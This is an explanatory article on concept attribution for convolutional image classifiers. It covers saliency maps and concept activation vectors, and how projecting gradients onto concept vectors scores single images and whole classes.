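# Concept attribution for convolutional image classifiers: projecting feature importance onto concept vectors, for single images and whole classes

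## What does concept attribution measure, and why not just highlight pixels?

Concept attribution methods explain an image classifier's decisions by measuring how much a property that people can recognise, such as "striped" or "wheel", matters to the score that a trained network gives a class, such as "zebra". Researchers call such a property a concept and usually define it with a set of example pictures. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) made stripes and zebras the standard illustration, and in some of its tests 30 pictures from a search engine were enough to define a concept.

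The older and better-known way to explain a classifier is to highlight the pixels that mattered most in a photograph. Highlighting shows where the evidence is but not what it is, and this limitation is the main argument for concept attribution.

### Inside a convolutional classifier

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A convolutional neural network (CNN) turns this grid into class scores through a sequence of layers. Its convolutional layers use filters, small blocks of weights that the network learns in training. *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), gives the example of a 32 by 32 pixel image and filters that each cover a 5 by 5 patch. The network multiplies the 75 numbers in a patch by the filter's 75 weights, then adds up the products and a constant. It repeats this calculation as it slides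 the filter across the image. The filter fits into 28 positions in each direction, so it produces a 28 by 28 grid of numbers, called a feature map or channel, and six filters produce six maps. High values in a map mark the places where the image resembles the filter's pattern.

This design suits photographs for two reasons, according to *Convolutional Neural Networks*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*. Each output depends only on neighbouring pixels, and the network applies the same small set of weights across the whole image, so shifting the input shifts the output. A filter that responds to stripes will therefore respond to them anywhere in the image.

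Two simpler operations usually accompany the filters. One, called ReLU, sets every negative number to zero, which keeps the stack of layers from collapsing into a single linear formula. The other, pooling, shrinks the maps. Max pooling, for instance, keeps only the largest value in each small block, so a block containing 1, 1, 5 and 6 becomes a single 6. Later filters take the earlier maps as input, so they cover more and more of the original picture. Li and colleagues show that filters in the first layer often pick out edges and colour contrasts, while deeper ones tend to respond to larger structures such as eyes or letters. Wu, Su and colleagues, in *Towards Global Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks with Concept Attribution*, reserve the word "feature" for a pattern that a filter detects. Other authors also use it for pixels, which causes confusion.

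At the end of the network, fully connected layers combine the features from earlier layers into one raw score per class, called a logit. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. CNNs dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020. Transformers, a different architecture, have since taken over much of the field, but CNNs are still widely used, and most work on concept attribution was developed for them.

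To explain such a network, one can split it in two at any layer without changing what it computes. The lower part, *f*, takes an image *x* and returns the activations, the outputs of all the units in that layer. The upper part, *h*, takes the activations and returns the logit for the class of interest. The zebra logit for the image is then *h*(*f*(*x*)). In the lecture's example, a split after the first set of filters yields 28 × 28 × 6 = 4,704 activations, so each photograph becomes a point in a space with 4,704 dimensions, the activation space of that layer. Real classifiers have larger activation spaces. A late layer of ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, has 2,048 channels on a 7 × 7 grid, or just over 100,000 activations.

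### Gradients and saliency maps

The gradient of the zebra logit lists the rate at which the logit changes with each input number. If brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises the logit by 0.03, the rate for that pixel is 3 per unit of brightness. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes all the rates in one backward pass. Because the network is a curved function, these rates hold only for small changes and may differ greatly from one photograph to another.

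Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned this list into a picture. They began from a linear classifier, where the size of a pixel's weight directly gives its importance. A CNN is far from linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the gradient supplies the weights. For each pixel they took the largest rate among its three colour values, ignoring the sign, and displayed the result as brightness. This is a saliency map. It marks the pixels that need to change least to move the score most. (They preferred logits to probabilities for their visualisations, because the probability of "zebra" can rise merely because the score for "horse" has fallen.)

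Such maps are somewhat useful for locating objects. In the 2013 ImageNet localization contest, Simonyan and colleagues drew boxes from their saliency maps and missed on 46.4% of the test images, with five guesses per image. The winner missed on 29.9%, but the network behind the saliency maps had been trained only on class labels, without object positions.

A saliency map is hard to interpret because the pixels it highlights can contain several features at once. If the bright area covers a zebra's flank, the network may have responded to the stripes, but the same pixels also contain a strong contrast of black and white, a short-haired coat and the curve of the animal's back. Wu and colleagues trace this ambiguity to the pixels themselves, because a pixel's meaning depends on the pixels around it. A person must therefore supply the interpretation, and people often get it wrong. When Kim and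 colleagues asked 50 people to judge from saliency maps which of two concepts mattered more, the participants were right only 52% of the time, with chance at 50%.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of a dog photograph for which the maps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Rudin argues that knowing which region a network uses does not tell us what the network does with it. Papers that show a map only for the correct class hide this problem.

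Recent evidence suggests that the maps may not even show what the network has learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained CNNs to tell cats from dogs using pictures with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, on half of each, or on none. The networks in the first group did use the watermark to classify images. Their performance fell from 0.92 to 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, when the watermark no longer matched the class. Yet all five attribution methods in the study highlighted the watermark in test images for every network, including those trained without watermarks. The presence of the watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance assigned to that area, while its relation to the class in training explained at most 3%. An edge detector, which used no information about the networks,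 produced similar pictures.

Part of this result is defensible, because a network may need to detect an uninformative watermark to discount it and recognise the animal underneath. That defence does not cover the networks trained without watermarks, which are the hardest cases for anyone who wants to read a saliency map as a record of what a model has learned. The experiment tested only five methods on one two-class task, so it does not show that every saliency map is unreliable.

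Each saliency map also explains only one image, which is a limitation when the question is about zebras in general. Kim and colleagues give the hypothetical example of two cat pictures whose maps highlight the ears more brightly in one than in the other. To judge how important ears are to the class "cat", someone would have to go through the pictures one by one and form an impression. Averaging the maps does not help, as Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) point out in *Best of both worlds*. The same pixel may belong to a flank in one photograph and to the sky in the next, so an average over a thousand maps would mostly show where in the frame the animal tends to appear.

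### From features to concepts

Kim and colleagues describe the mismatch between networks and people in terms of two vector spaces. The axes of the first are the network's own quantities, pixels and activations, and the axes of the second are the concepts people use to describe what they see. Interpreting a model means translating from the first space into the second, and Kim and colleagues accept that no translation will cover every human concept.

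Concept attribution attempts the translation one concept at a time. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) presents it as an extension of ordinary attribution from variables that appear explicitly in the data to variables that don't. The stripes in a photograph of a zebra, for example, are a pattern across thousands of pixel values, and no single value stands for "striped". Any score for the stripes therefore has to come from the network's internal response to that pattern.

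Most methods compute concept attributions in two stages. The first is feature attribution, which scores the network's internal features. For a zebra photograph, the researcher measures how strongly each activation at a chosen layer affects the zebra logit. The usual measure is again a gradient, but with respect to the activations instead of the pixels. The result is the feature importance vector, which has one number per unit. It is nearly impossible to interpret by itself because it contains thousands of scores for patterns that mostly have no name.

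The second stage turns these scores into concept scores. The researcher finds a concept vector, a direction in activation space that represents "striped", by comparing the layer's response to striped pictures with its response to other pictures. The method then projects the feature importance vector onto the concept vector. The concept's score is positive if the zebra logit rises as the activations move towards "striped", negative if the logit falls, and close to zero if it barely changes.

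Wu and colleagues made this pattern explicit in 2020. They observed that earlier methods had implicitly followed the two stages, using gradients in the first and projecting onto a concept vector in the second. Their own method keeps the stages but replaces the gradient. Separating the stages is useful because either can fail on its own. Gradients may be a poor measure of which features matter, and a concept vector may point towards something other than the concept, such as grass, if most of the striped examples contain it. A single final number doesn't show which stage failed, so Wu and colleagues evaluate the results of each separately.

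Concept attribution shares some of the problems of saliency maps, because its first stage is the same kind of calculation at a different layer. Clark and colleagues call for scrutiny of any workflow that builds on feature attribution, but they tested only attributions to pixels. How far visual salience distorts scores deeper in a network is still an open question. Concept attribution also measures only the concepts that a researcher chooses to test, so a test of stripes, hooves and grass would not reveal that a network relies on the colour of the sky.

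An explanation can use both concepts and pixels. *CE-FAM* (2025) criticises saliency maps for leaving the user to work out what a region means. It predicts concepts, marks the region for each, and estimates each concept's effect on the class score. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) also draws saliency maps for individual concepts, so the user sees where a concept appears and how it contributes to the prediction.

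### One photograph or a whole class

Concept scores can support both local and global explanations. A local explanation covers the prediction for one image, such as how much stripes mattered to the zebra score of a particular photograph. A global explanation covers how the model treats a class, such as how much stripes matter when it scores zebras in general. Schrouff and colleagues illustrate the difference with a medical example, comparing why a model gave one patient a diagnosis with why it gives that diagnosis to a set of patients. A doctor treating one patient needs a local explanation, while a hospital deciding whether to adopt the model needs a global one.

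A concept's importance for a single image can easily differ from its importance for the whole class. If a zebra stands in tall grass with only its muzzle showing, the network may still recognise it, but stripes would contribute little to that prediction, even if they matter most for the class overall. It would be misleading to explain this prediction with the global result or to generalise from the local one.

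Concept scores are better suited than pixel scores to describing a class because the concept vector stays fixed while the photographs change. The score for "striped" refers to the same direction in activation space wherever the animal stands in the frame. Most global methods therefore compute a score for each image separately and then report a summary.

### Present, encoded, used

A sentence such as "the model recognises stripes" can mean at least three things, and much confusion about concept explanations comes from failing to distinguish them.

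It can mean that the photograph contains stripes and the model detects them. Presence is a fact about the image, and a person can usually check it by looking. Some systems estimate it explicitly. *SketchXplain* (2026) uses a concept bottleneck, a network that first predicts which concepts an image contains and then predicts the class from those concepts. It keeps the concept predictions, which show the user whether a concept is present, separate from the weights, which show how much each concept matters to the class label.

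The sentence can also mean that a layer encodes stripes, that is, its activations carry enough information to tell striped pictures from others. Under the usual test, as stated in *FastCAV* (2025), the model has learned a concept by a given layer if a classifier can separate the activations for the concept's images from those for random images. The test examines only *f*, the lower part of the network, so it shows that the information is available at the cut but not that *h*, the upper part, uses it. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) reports this as a known weakness of probing, which means training a small classifier on a network's activations. Because the probe is trained independently of the network, it may pick up a correlation that the network does not use.

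Finally, it can mean that stripes affect the output, which is what concept attribution tries to measure. Schrouff and colleagues built an example of a network that encodes a concept without using it. They generated noisy images of bars that were red or green and horizontal or vertical, with colour independent of orientation, and trained a small network to classify the orientation. It reached 100% accuracy on test images, and colour could not have helped. They still found reliable directions for both colour and orientation in its activations. The network was fully connected, not a CNN, but one example is enough to show that encoding does not imply use.

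A concept can also be present in an image without the classifier using it, or receive a positive score when it is absent. A classifier may accurately encode the stripes in a photograph full of them, yet base its zebra score on the dry savannah in the background. With a picture of a plain brown horse, the zebra logit may well rise as the activations move towards "striped". Because a gradient describes the effect of such a small change, the concept then receives a positive score even though the photograph has no stripes.

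## How does a concept become a vector inside the network?

Kim and colleagues introduced the best-known kind of concept vector, the concept activation vector (CAV), and most later methods are variations on it.

### From pictures to a direction

To make a CAV for "striped", a researcher collects pictures of striped things and a comparison set, usually of random photographs. The lower part of the network, *f*, converts each picture *x* into its activations *a* = *f*(*x*) at the chosen layer. The researcher then keeps the network fixed and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The classifier learns a list of weights *w*, one per activation, and a constant *b*. It labels a picture "striped" if *w* · *a* + *b* is positive, where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.

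The points where this sum is zero form a flat boundary between the two sets, and *w* is perpendicular to it. Dividing *w* by its length gives the CAV, *v* = *w* / ‖*w*‖, a unit vector that points towards the striped side.

The choice of comparison set affects the result, because the vector captures whatever distinguishes the concept examples from that set. Kim and colleagues also describe relative CAVs, which contrast related concepts. For example, using dotted and meshed textures as the counterexamples to striped ones keeps much of what all textures share out of the vector.

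This procedure always produces a vector, even from two sets of random pictures. In a space with 100,000 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any 120 pictures perfectly, whatever their labels, so researchers need to test the classifier on pictures it was not trained on. It also helps to sort pictures by their similarity to the vector. When Kim and colleagues did this with pictures of stripes and a CAV for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, so the vector may have captured business suits.

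*FastCAV* tested three networks and found that the classifier remained accurate with more than 60 pictures per set. It recommends at least that many, twice the number that Kim and colleagues used in some of their tests. It also tracked texture concepts in a ResNet-50 during training and found that early and middle layers generally separated textures better than the last ones. "Wave" ranked first among the concepts in the first block of layers but 32nd in the final block, while "lined" stayed near the top throughout. A CAV is therefore specific to one layer of one network, and a concept that is easy to find in one layer may be hard to find in another.

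### Where in the picture?

A linear classifier takes a single list of numbers as input, so Kim and colleagues flatten all the channels of a convolutional layer into one list. In the late ResNet-50 layer with 2,048 channels, each channel has 49 separate weights, one for every position in its grid. A stripe detector's response in the top left corner is therefore a separate input from its response in the centre, and with only a few dozen examples the classifier may partly learn where the stripes were in those images.

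Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2020), in *Concept attribution*, object that flattening breaks up the spatial structure and can produce millions of dimensions. They instead pool each channel's grid into one number, which would leave 2,048 activations in this example, and they report that this improved the fit of their concept vectors. If the pooling takes an average, it gives a channel the same weight at every position. That suits stripes, which can appear anywhere, but would not suit a concept that depends on position, such as "sky above the animal".

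Researchers can also use pixel-level labels, if someone has outlined the concept in each picture. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *GCPV*, describe the best-known method of this kind, Net2Vec. It learns one weight per channel and applies the same weights at every location, which gives a map of scores, Σ*ₖ* *vₖaₖ*, where *k* runs over the channels. Training adjusts the weights until the map, enlarged to the size of the picture, matches the outline as closely as possible. The grass around a zebra then serves as a counterexample within the same picture, so the vector is less likely to represent grass by mistake. The drawback is the labour of outlining. (Other methods find vectors without any concept labels.)

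### Properties that come in degrees

Some concepts are matters of degree. A pathologist looking for breast cancer wants to know how large the cell nuclei are and how irregular their texture is, and a division into "large" and "not large" would discard most of that information. Graziani and colleagues use regression concept vectors for such properties. They measure the property in each picture, for instance by counting the pixels inside the outlines of the nuclei, and fit a linear formula that predicts the measurement *c* from the activations:

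*c*(*x*) = *v* · *a* + error

The concept vector is *v* scaled to unit length. Moving the activations along it raises the predicted size of the nuclei. The measurements can come from about 30 or more pictures, and a doctor can choose which measurements to use to test a specific expectation, such as that changes in colour should not affect the diagnosis.

With 30 pictures and 2,048 weights, infinitely many vectors fit the measurements perfectly, and most would predict badly on new pictures. Graziani and colleagues therefore test ridge regression, which minimises the squared errors plus a penalty, λ‖*v*‖². A larger λ makes the weights smaller and the fit less exact.

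### Separating a concept is not the same as encoding it

Fitting either the classifier or the regression finds the weights that best predict the concept. These weights can point in a different direction from the change in activations when the concept appears.

Suppose a layer has only two units. The first responds to both stripes and brightness, and the second responds only to brightness. The layer's activation is then (*s* + *n*, *n*). Here *s* is the concept signal, which is 1 for striped pictures and 0 for others, and *n* is the brightness, which varies a lot but is unrelated to stripes. Researchers call an unrelated influence like *n* a distractor.

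Adding stripes to a picture without changing its brightness moves the activation by (1, 0), so this is the direction in which the layer encodes the concept. But a classifier with the weights (1, 0) would do badly, because its output, *s* + *n*, mixes stripes with brightness. The weights (1, −1) work perfectly, because the −1, whose only role is to cancel out the brightness, gives (*s* + *n*) − *n* = *s*.

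If a class's score is just the second activation, *n*, its gradient is (0, 1) and stripes have no effect on the score. Projecting the gradient onto the concept direction (1, 0) correctly gives 0. Projecting it onto the classifier's weights, (1, −1), gives −1, or about −0.71 after scaling the weights to unit length. The CAV would wrongly suggest that stripes count against the class in every picture, when the score falls only because a step along (1, −1) also lowers the brightness signal.

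The same mismatch can hide a real effect. If the score is the sum of the two activations, *s* + 2*n*, it rises with stripes, but its gradient, (1, 1), has zero projection onto (1, −1).

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) demonstrate the problem with simulated data in *Navigating Neural Space*. They built a two-dimensional model whose output did not depend on the concept, then rotated the distractor direction. The sensitivity measured with a classifier-based CAV changed with the angle, even though the model stayed the same.

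### Taking the difference of means

Their solution is to reverse the regression. Instead of predicting the concept label *t* from the activations, they predict each activation from the label. The result is the pattern CAV:

*v*(pattern) = cov(*a*, *t*) / var(*t*)

Here cov is the covariance, which measures how each activation varies with the label, and var is the variance of the label. When the label only records whether the concept is present or absent, the formula reduces to a subtraction:

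*v*(pattern) = mean activation with the concept − mean activation without it

In the two-unit example, this gives (1, 0) if striped and plain pictures are equally bright on average. If the striped ones are brighter by 0.5, it gives (1.5, 0.5), and the class that depends only on brightness again appears to respond to stripes. Averaging removes distractors that vary independently of the concept, but not those that tend to occur with it. Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concepts to future work.

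The pattern CAV also scales correctly with a unit's output. If the output becomes 1,000 times larger, the change that stripes cause in it and the unit's entry in the pattern CAV also become 1,000 times larger. The unit's weight in ordinary logistic regression would instead shrink to a thousandth, because that leaves the predictions unchanged.

*FastCAV* arrived at almost the same formula in search of speed:

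*v*(FastCAV) ∝ mean activation with the concept − mean activation of all pictures

The overall mean lies on the line between the means of the two sets, so this vector has the same direction as the pattern CAV, and the two are identical when scaled to unit length.

*FastCAV* compared its method with a linear support vector machine, the usual classifier for CAVs, which finds the boundary with the widest margin. The new method was 46 times faster on average. For ResNet-50, it took 1.1 seconds per vector instead of 135 and separated held-out pictures about as well, with an accuracy of 89% compared with 87% for the support vector machine.

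*FastCAV* presents its method as a drop-in replacement for the classifier, although the two can give different directions. They agree when the activations of each set form a Gaussian cloud with the same spread in every direction, because the difference of means is then also the best separating direction. In the two-unit example, the clouds stretch along the brightness direction, (1, 1), so the two vectors differ.

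Real networks fall in between. Across seven networks, the average cosine similarity between the two kinds of vector ranged from 0.81 to 0.90, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. *FastCAV* describes this as high agreement, but ResNet-50's average of 0.84 corresponds to an angle of about 33 degrees. In one layer of a vision transformer, the classifier identified a concept with 95% accuracy, while the difference of means reached 55%. Gaps of more than 25 percentage points occurred for only 2.8% of vectors, and more of them favoured the difference of means than the classifier.

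### Does the pattern CAV work better in real networks?

To test which vector is closer to the true concept direction, Pahde and colleagues added concepts to pictures themselves so that they could measure that direction. They put a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma pictures in a skin cancer dataset and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group of another dataset. They also generated cartoon birds in ten classes. They defined each class by a single part, such as a red wing of a certain shape, and randomized all other parts. For each test picture, they made one version with the concept and one without, and took the difference between the two activations as the true direction.

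The pattern CAV was closer to the true direction than the support vector machine's (SVM's) CAV in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, a standard CNN, on all three datasets. The SVM was better at separating the pictures, as expected. Its CAV came closer to the true direction when the activations were rescaled first, but the pattern CAV was still closer. The test favors the pattern CAV because the true direction is also a difference of activations, but it is still the right test for anyone who wants to know how adding a concept changes a class score.

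Pahde and colleagues also used the cartoon birds to test importance scores, since a network can only recognise each class by its defining part. They projected the gradient for each picture onto the vector for that part and measured how consistently the results had the same sign. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, pattern CAVs gave the same sign for every picture of a class, while classifier-based CAVs were less consistent. In ResNet-18, every method was perfectly consistent. The measure doesn't check whether the sign is correct, so a vector that wrongly gave every picture a negative score would also get a perfect result.

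They also used the vectors to make networks unlearn the artificial cues, by training each network further with a penalty on the squared projection of its gradient onto the CAV. They then tested each network on pictures that all contained the cue. On the skin pictures with timestamps, VGG16's accuracy was 28% before correction, 36% after correction with the support vector machine's CAV and 69% after correction with the pattern CAV. On the X-rays, the figures were 50%, 70% and 75%.

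The pattern CAV did not always do better. For ResNet-18 on the X-rays, a logistic regression CAV reached 74%, against 67% for the pattern CAV. On the timestamp task, correcting ResNet-18 with the pattern CAV reduced its accuracy on clean pictures from 84% to 76%. No vector changed ResNet-18's accuracy on skin pictures with sticking plasters, which were a real cue, perhaps because the network hardly relied on the plasters.

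These results favour the pattern CAV for measuring how a concept affects a score. Pahde and colleagues still recommend a classifier for detecting whether a concept is present, because it is designed for that task. Regression concept vectors also predict the concept from the activations, so they share the classifier's weakness. The covariance formula would also work for measured properties, but Pahde and colleagues tested it only on concepts that are present or absent.

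### How much the vector depends on the sample

A different set of example pictures would give a somewhat different CAV. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) measures this variation by summing the variances of the vector's entries. For the usual methods, including the difference of means and logistic regression, this sum is O(1/*N*), where *N* is the number of pictures, so it shrinks at least as fast as 1/*N* as pictures are added.

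If the concept vector is a difference of means and the samples are independent, its variance is the total variance of the striped activations divided by the number of striped pictures, plus the same quantity for the comparison set. Doubling both sets halves the variance, but the typical error is the square root of the variance, so halving the error takes four times as many pictures. Even when the vector is stable, the score for a whole class may still be unstable.

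At ordinary sample sizes, the variation can be large. *FastCAV* kept the concept pictures fixed and drew 30 different random comparison sets of 60 pictures. For ResNet-50, the support vector machine's CAVs for a given concept had an average pairwise cosine similarity of only 0.40, compared with 0.82 for the difference of means. Part of this gap comes from randomness in training the support vector machine. The experiment does not measure the variation that a new set of striped pictures would cause. More random photographs cannot correct for this, because if all the striped examples are fabrics, the CAV will only represent striped fabric more consistently.

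### Concepts that do not fit one direction

Representing a concept with a single vector assumes that all its examples lie on the same side of the others. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives a counterexample with a network that classifies tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Training requires the network to separate the four classes, but not to put the two striped animals together. Suppose that the four classes form clusters at the corners of a square, with tigers and zebras at opposite corners. A straight line can cut off any one corner, so the network can recognise every class, but no straight line separates striped animals from plain ones. The difference of means also fails to give a direction, because both means lie at the centre of the square and their difference is zero.

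Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the vector with a region of activation space. They start from a kernel, a function that is large when two points are close together and small when they are far apart. A point's concept density is its average closeness to the examples with the concept minus its average closeness to those without it. A support vector machine based on the same kernel draws a curved boundary around the areas where examples with the concept predominate, and these areas can be disconnected.

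Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the regions on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and photographs of 200 bird species, with 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept. The regions identified concepts in new examples more accurately than linear classifiers did, especially in the network's last layers. From this, they conclude that a network can encode a concept well even when no flat boundary separates the positive examples from the negative ones.

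Crabbé and van der Schaar also calculated what share of each class falls inside a concept's region. Across classes and concepts, this share correlated with the proportion of examples that showed the concept, at 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds. For the usual CAV score, which counts how often the projection of the gradient is positive, the correlations were 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52. They take this as evidence that regions give better explanations, but the two scores measure different things. The share inside a region doesn't involve the gradient, so it measures how often a concept is present in a class, not whether the network uses it. The CAV score is meant to measure that use, so there is no reason to expect it to match the concept's frequency.

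Mikriukov and colleagues still represent concepts as vectors but allow several per concept. Their method, guided concept projection vectors, finds the vector of channel weights that best reproduces the outline of each outlined object. It then groups similar vectors and averages each group. A concept yields one group if its examples are all alike and several sub-concepts if they vary.

Mikriukov and colleagues applied the method to two object detectors, networks that both locate and name objects. In one of them, YOLOv5, the vectors for "car" formed three groups, for near, middle-distance and distant cars. The vectors for cars, buses and trucks overlapped, and one group of mostly cars also contained pickup trucks, which the dataset labels as trucks. They suggest dividing the "truck" label into finer categories. Averaging the individual vectors into one per concept reproduced the outlines better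 than Net2Vec for six of seven categories, measured by each method's best overlap.

These experiments show where a network encodes a concept and how varied the encoding is, but they do not measure the concept's effect on the network's output. The vectors could be used to measure that effect, with separate scores for near and distant cars. However, their weights are learned by predicting an outline from the activations, so some of them may only cancel out distractors.

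## How does projecting feature importance onto a concept vector score one image?

Once a researcher has a concept vector for "striped", scoring a photograph takes little extra work. The score is the dot product of the photograph's feature importance vector, here the gradient ∇*h*(*a*) of the zebra logit, with the unit concept vector *v*. Kim and colleagues call it conceptual sensitivity:

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*a*) · *v*

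One backward pass supplies the gradient for a given image and class, however many concepts the researcher then tests.

### Why the dot product is a rate of change

Kim and colleagues define the score as a limit. They move the activations a small distance ε along the concept vector, divide the resulting change in the logit by ε, and let ε shrink to zero:

*S*(*x*) = lim [*h*(*a* + ε*v*) − *h*(*a*)] / ε

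The step changes the activation of unit *i* by ε*vᵢ*. If *gᵢ* is the rate at which the logit changes with that unit, the unit contributes about *gᵢ* × ε*vᵢ* to the change in the logit. Adding up the units gives

*h*(*a* + ε*v*) − *h*(*a*) ≈ ε Σ*ᵢ* *gᵢvᵢ* = ε (∇*h*(*a*) · *v*)

The error in this approximation shrinks faster than ε, so dividing by ε and taking the limit leaves exactly the dot product. In a layer with two units, importance (2, 1) and concept vector (0.6, 0.8) give a score of 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. A step of 0.01 along the concept vector therefore raises the logit by about 0.02.

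The sign of the score is easy to interpret, but its size is harder. The score equals the length of the gradient times the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the concept vector. If one photograph's gradient is twice as long as another's, a concept at the same angle to both gradients gets a score twice as large on the first photograph. Comparing two concepts on one photograph avoids this problem, because the gradient is the same for both.

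The size of the score also depends on how the layer scales its activations. *Concept Gradient* (Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tiny network whose output is 0.1 times one concept plus 1 times another, so the second concept matters ten times as much. One hidden layer stores the first concept at a hundredth of its value. In that layer, a step of length 1 along the first concept raises the concept by 100 and the output by 10, while the same step along the second concept raises the output by 1. Conceptual sensitivity therefore wrongly ranks the first concept higher.

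To fix this, they measure the change in the output per unit of the concept instead of per unit of distance in the layer. If a linear formula with weights *w* predicts the concept from the activations, this means dividing ∇*h* · *w* by ‖*w*‖² instead of ‖*w*‖. In the example, this gives the correct scores, 0.1 and 1. The change in scaling never affects a score's sign. When Bai and colleagues compared several ways of scaling the scores of a bird classifier, the results were almost identical, probably because trained networks rarely have such extreme differences in scale.

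Even with the right scale, the score has two limits. First, it describes only small steps, so it can be close to zero for a photograph whose stripes have already raised the logit as far as they can. Second, in the last layer before the logits, the score is the same for every photograph. The logit there is a linear function, *h*(*a*) = *w* · *a* + *b*, and its gradient is the class weights *w* whatever the input, so "striped" gets the same zebra score for a zebra and a brown horse.

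### When concept vectors overlap

Researchers usually test several concepts, and the vectors for related concepts often point in similar directions. Suppose the zebra logit rises by 1 for each unit increase in a layer's first activation and does not depend on the second. The importance vector is then (1, 0). Suppose also that the concept vector is (1, 0) for "striped" and (0.6, 0.8) for "zigzag".

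Scoring each concept separately gives

- striped: (1, 0) · (1, 0) = 1
- zigzag: (1, 0) · (0.6, 0.8) = 0.6

"Zigzag" scores 0.6 only because its vector points partly along "striped". The two scores add up to 1.6, although no step of length 1 in this layer can raise the logit by more than 1. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) scores concepts separately and warns against adding up such scores, because concepts like "car" and "wheel" cover some of the same evidence.

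The alternative is to ask how much of each concept vector it takes to build the importance vector:

(1, 0) = *s*₁(1, 0) + *s*₂(0.6, 0.8)

Only the "zigzag" vector has a nonzero second entry, and the importance vector's second entry is 0. The joint solution is therefore *s*₁ = 1 and *s*₂ = 0, which assigns all the importance to "striped".

For any number of concepts, put the concept vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix *C* and call the importance vector *g*. The two sets of scores are

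separate: *Cᵀg*

joint: (*CᵀC*)⁻¹*Cᵀg*

The matrix *CᵀC* contains the overlaps between the concept vectors, here 0.6, and its inverse removes the double counting. If the vectors are at right angles, there is no double counting and the scores agree. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) uses the same correction to decompose an image's activations instead of the importance vector. The joint solution is unique only if no concept vector is a linear combination of the others, an assumption that *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) states.

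### Interpretable Basis Decomposition

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, built an explanation method on the joint solution. They worked mainly with networks that average each channel of the last convolutional layer over all positions and feed the averages to a linear layer. For such a network, the importance vector for class *k* is the list of class weights *wₖ*, and they write it as a sum of concept vectors plus a remainder:

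*wₖ* = *s*₁*q*₁ + *s*₂*q*₂ + … + *sₙqₙ* + *r*

Here *q*₁ to *qₙ* are the concept vectors, *s*₁ to *sₙ* are their coefficients, and *r* is the residual, the part of the class weights that the concept vectors do not reproduce.

The concept vectors come from Broden, a collection of images in which people have outlined and labelled objects and their parts. Zhou and colleagues kept the 660 concepts that had at least 10 images, from about 30,000 images in all. For each concept, they trained a classifier to predict from the activations at one position of the grid whether the concept appears there. They then subtracted the mean from the classifier's weights and scaled the result to unit length. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) point out in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* that CAVs are made in basically the same way. Zhou and colleagues use the vectors together to rebuild the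 class weights, whereas CAVs are used to test each concept's effect separately.

With 660 concepts, an ordinary least-squares fit would produce a long list with many negative coefficients. Zhou and colleagues want a short list with only positive coefficients, because people find it hard to understand a negated concept. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024), which decomposes image representations in a similar way, makes the same choice because some concepts, such as "tiger", have no opposite the way "day" has "night".

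The method builds the short list greedily because there are about 10¹⁶ ways to choose seven concepts from 660, too many to try. It starts with the single concept that leaves the smallest residual. It then adds one concept at a time, trying every remaining concept and keeping the one that leaves the smallest residual. At each step it refits all the coefficients, keeping them positive. Choosing seven concepts this way takes about 4,600 small fits, but it may miss a better combination.

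### From class weights to one photograph

The coefficients describe the class, so they are the same for every photograph. To explain one prediction, Zhou and colleagues multiply both sides of the decomposition by the photograph's activations:

*hₖ*(*a*) = *s*₁(*q*₁ · *a*) + … + *sₙ*(*qₙ* · *a*) + *r* · *a* + *bₖ*

Each term *s*(*q* · *a*) is the contribution of one concept. It is large when the concept's coefficient for the class is large and the photograph's activations point strongly along the concept vector. Unlike conceptual sensitivity in this layer, it differs between a photograph of a zebra and one of a teapot. The concepts' contributions, the residual's contribution and the constant *bₖ* add up exactly to the logit.

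In the main example, a network classified a photograph as a topiary garden. "Hedge" contributed 20.99% of the score, followed by "palm" (7.57%), "tail" (6.60%), "brush" (5.72%), "sculpture" (5.17%), "sheep" (4.53%) and "flower" (3.44%). The residual contributed the remaining 45.97%. Gardeners often clip topiary into animal shapes, which may be why "tail" and "sheep" contributed to the score.

The method can also show where each contribution comes from. The activations *a* are averages over the positions of the last convolutional layer, and it makes no difference whether one averages first and then takes the dot product or the other way round:

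*s*(*q* · average of *A*) = average of *s*(*q* · *A*)

Here *A* stands for the activations at each position. The values inside the average on the right form a heatmap for the concept. On a 7 × 7 grid, if the "hedge" map is 4.9 at ten positions and 0 at the other 39, its average is 1, so the contribution of "hedge" is 1. Adding the maps for all the concepts and the residual gives the ordinary class activation map, which shows only how much each position adds to the class score.

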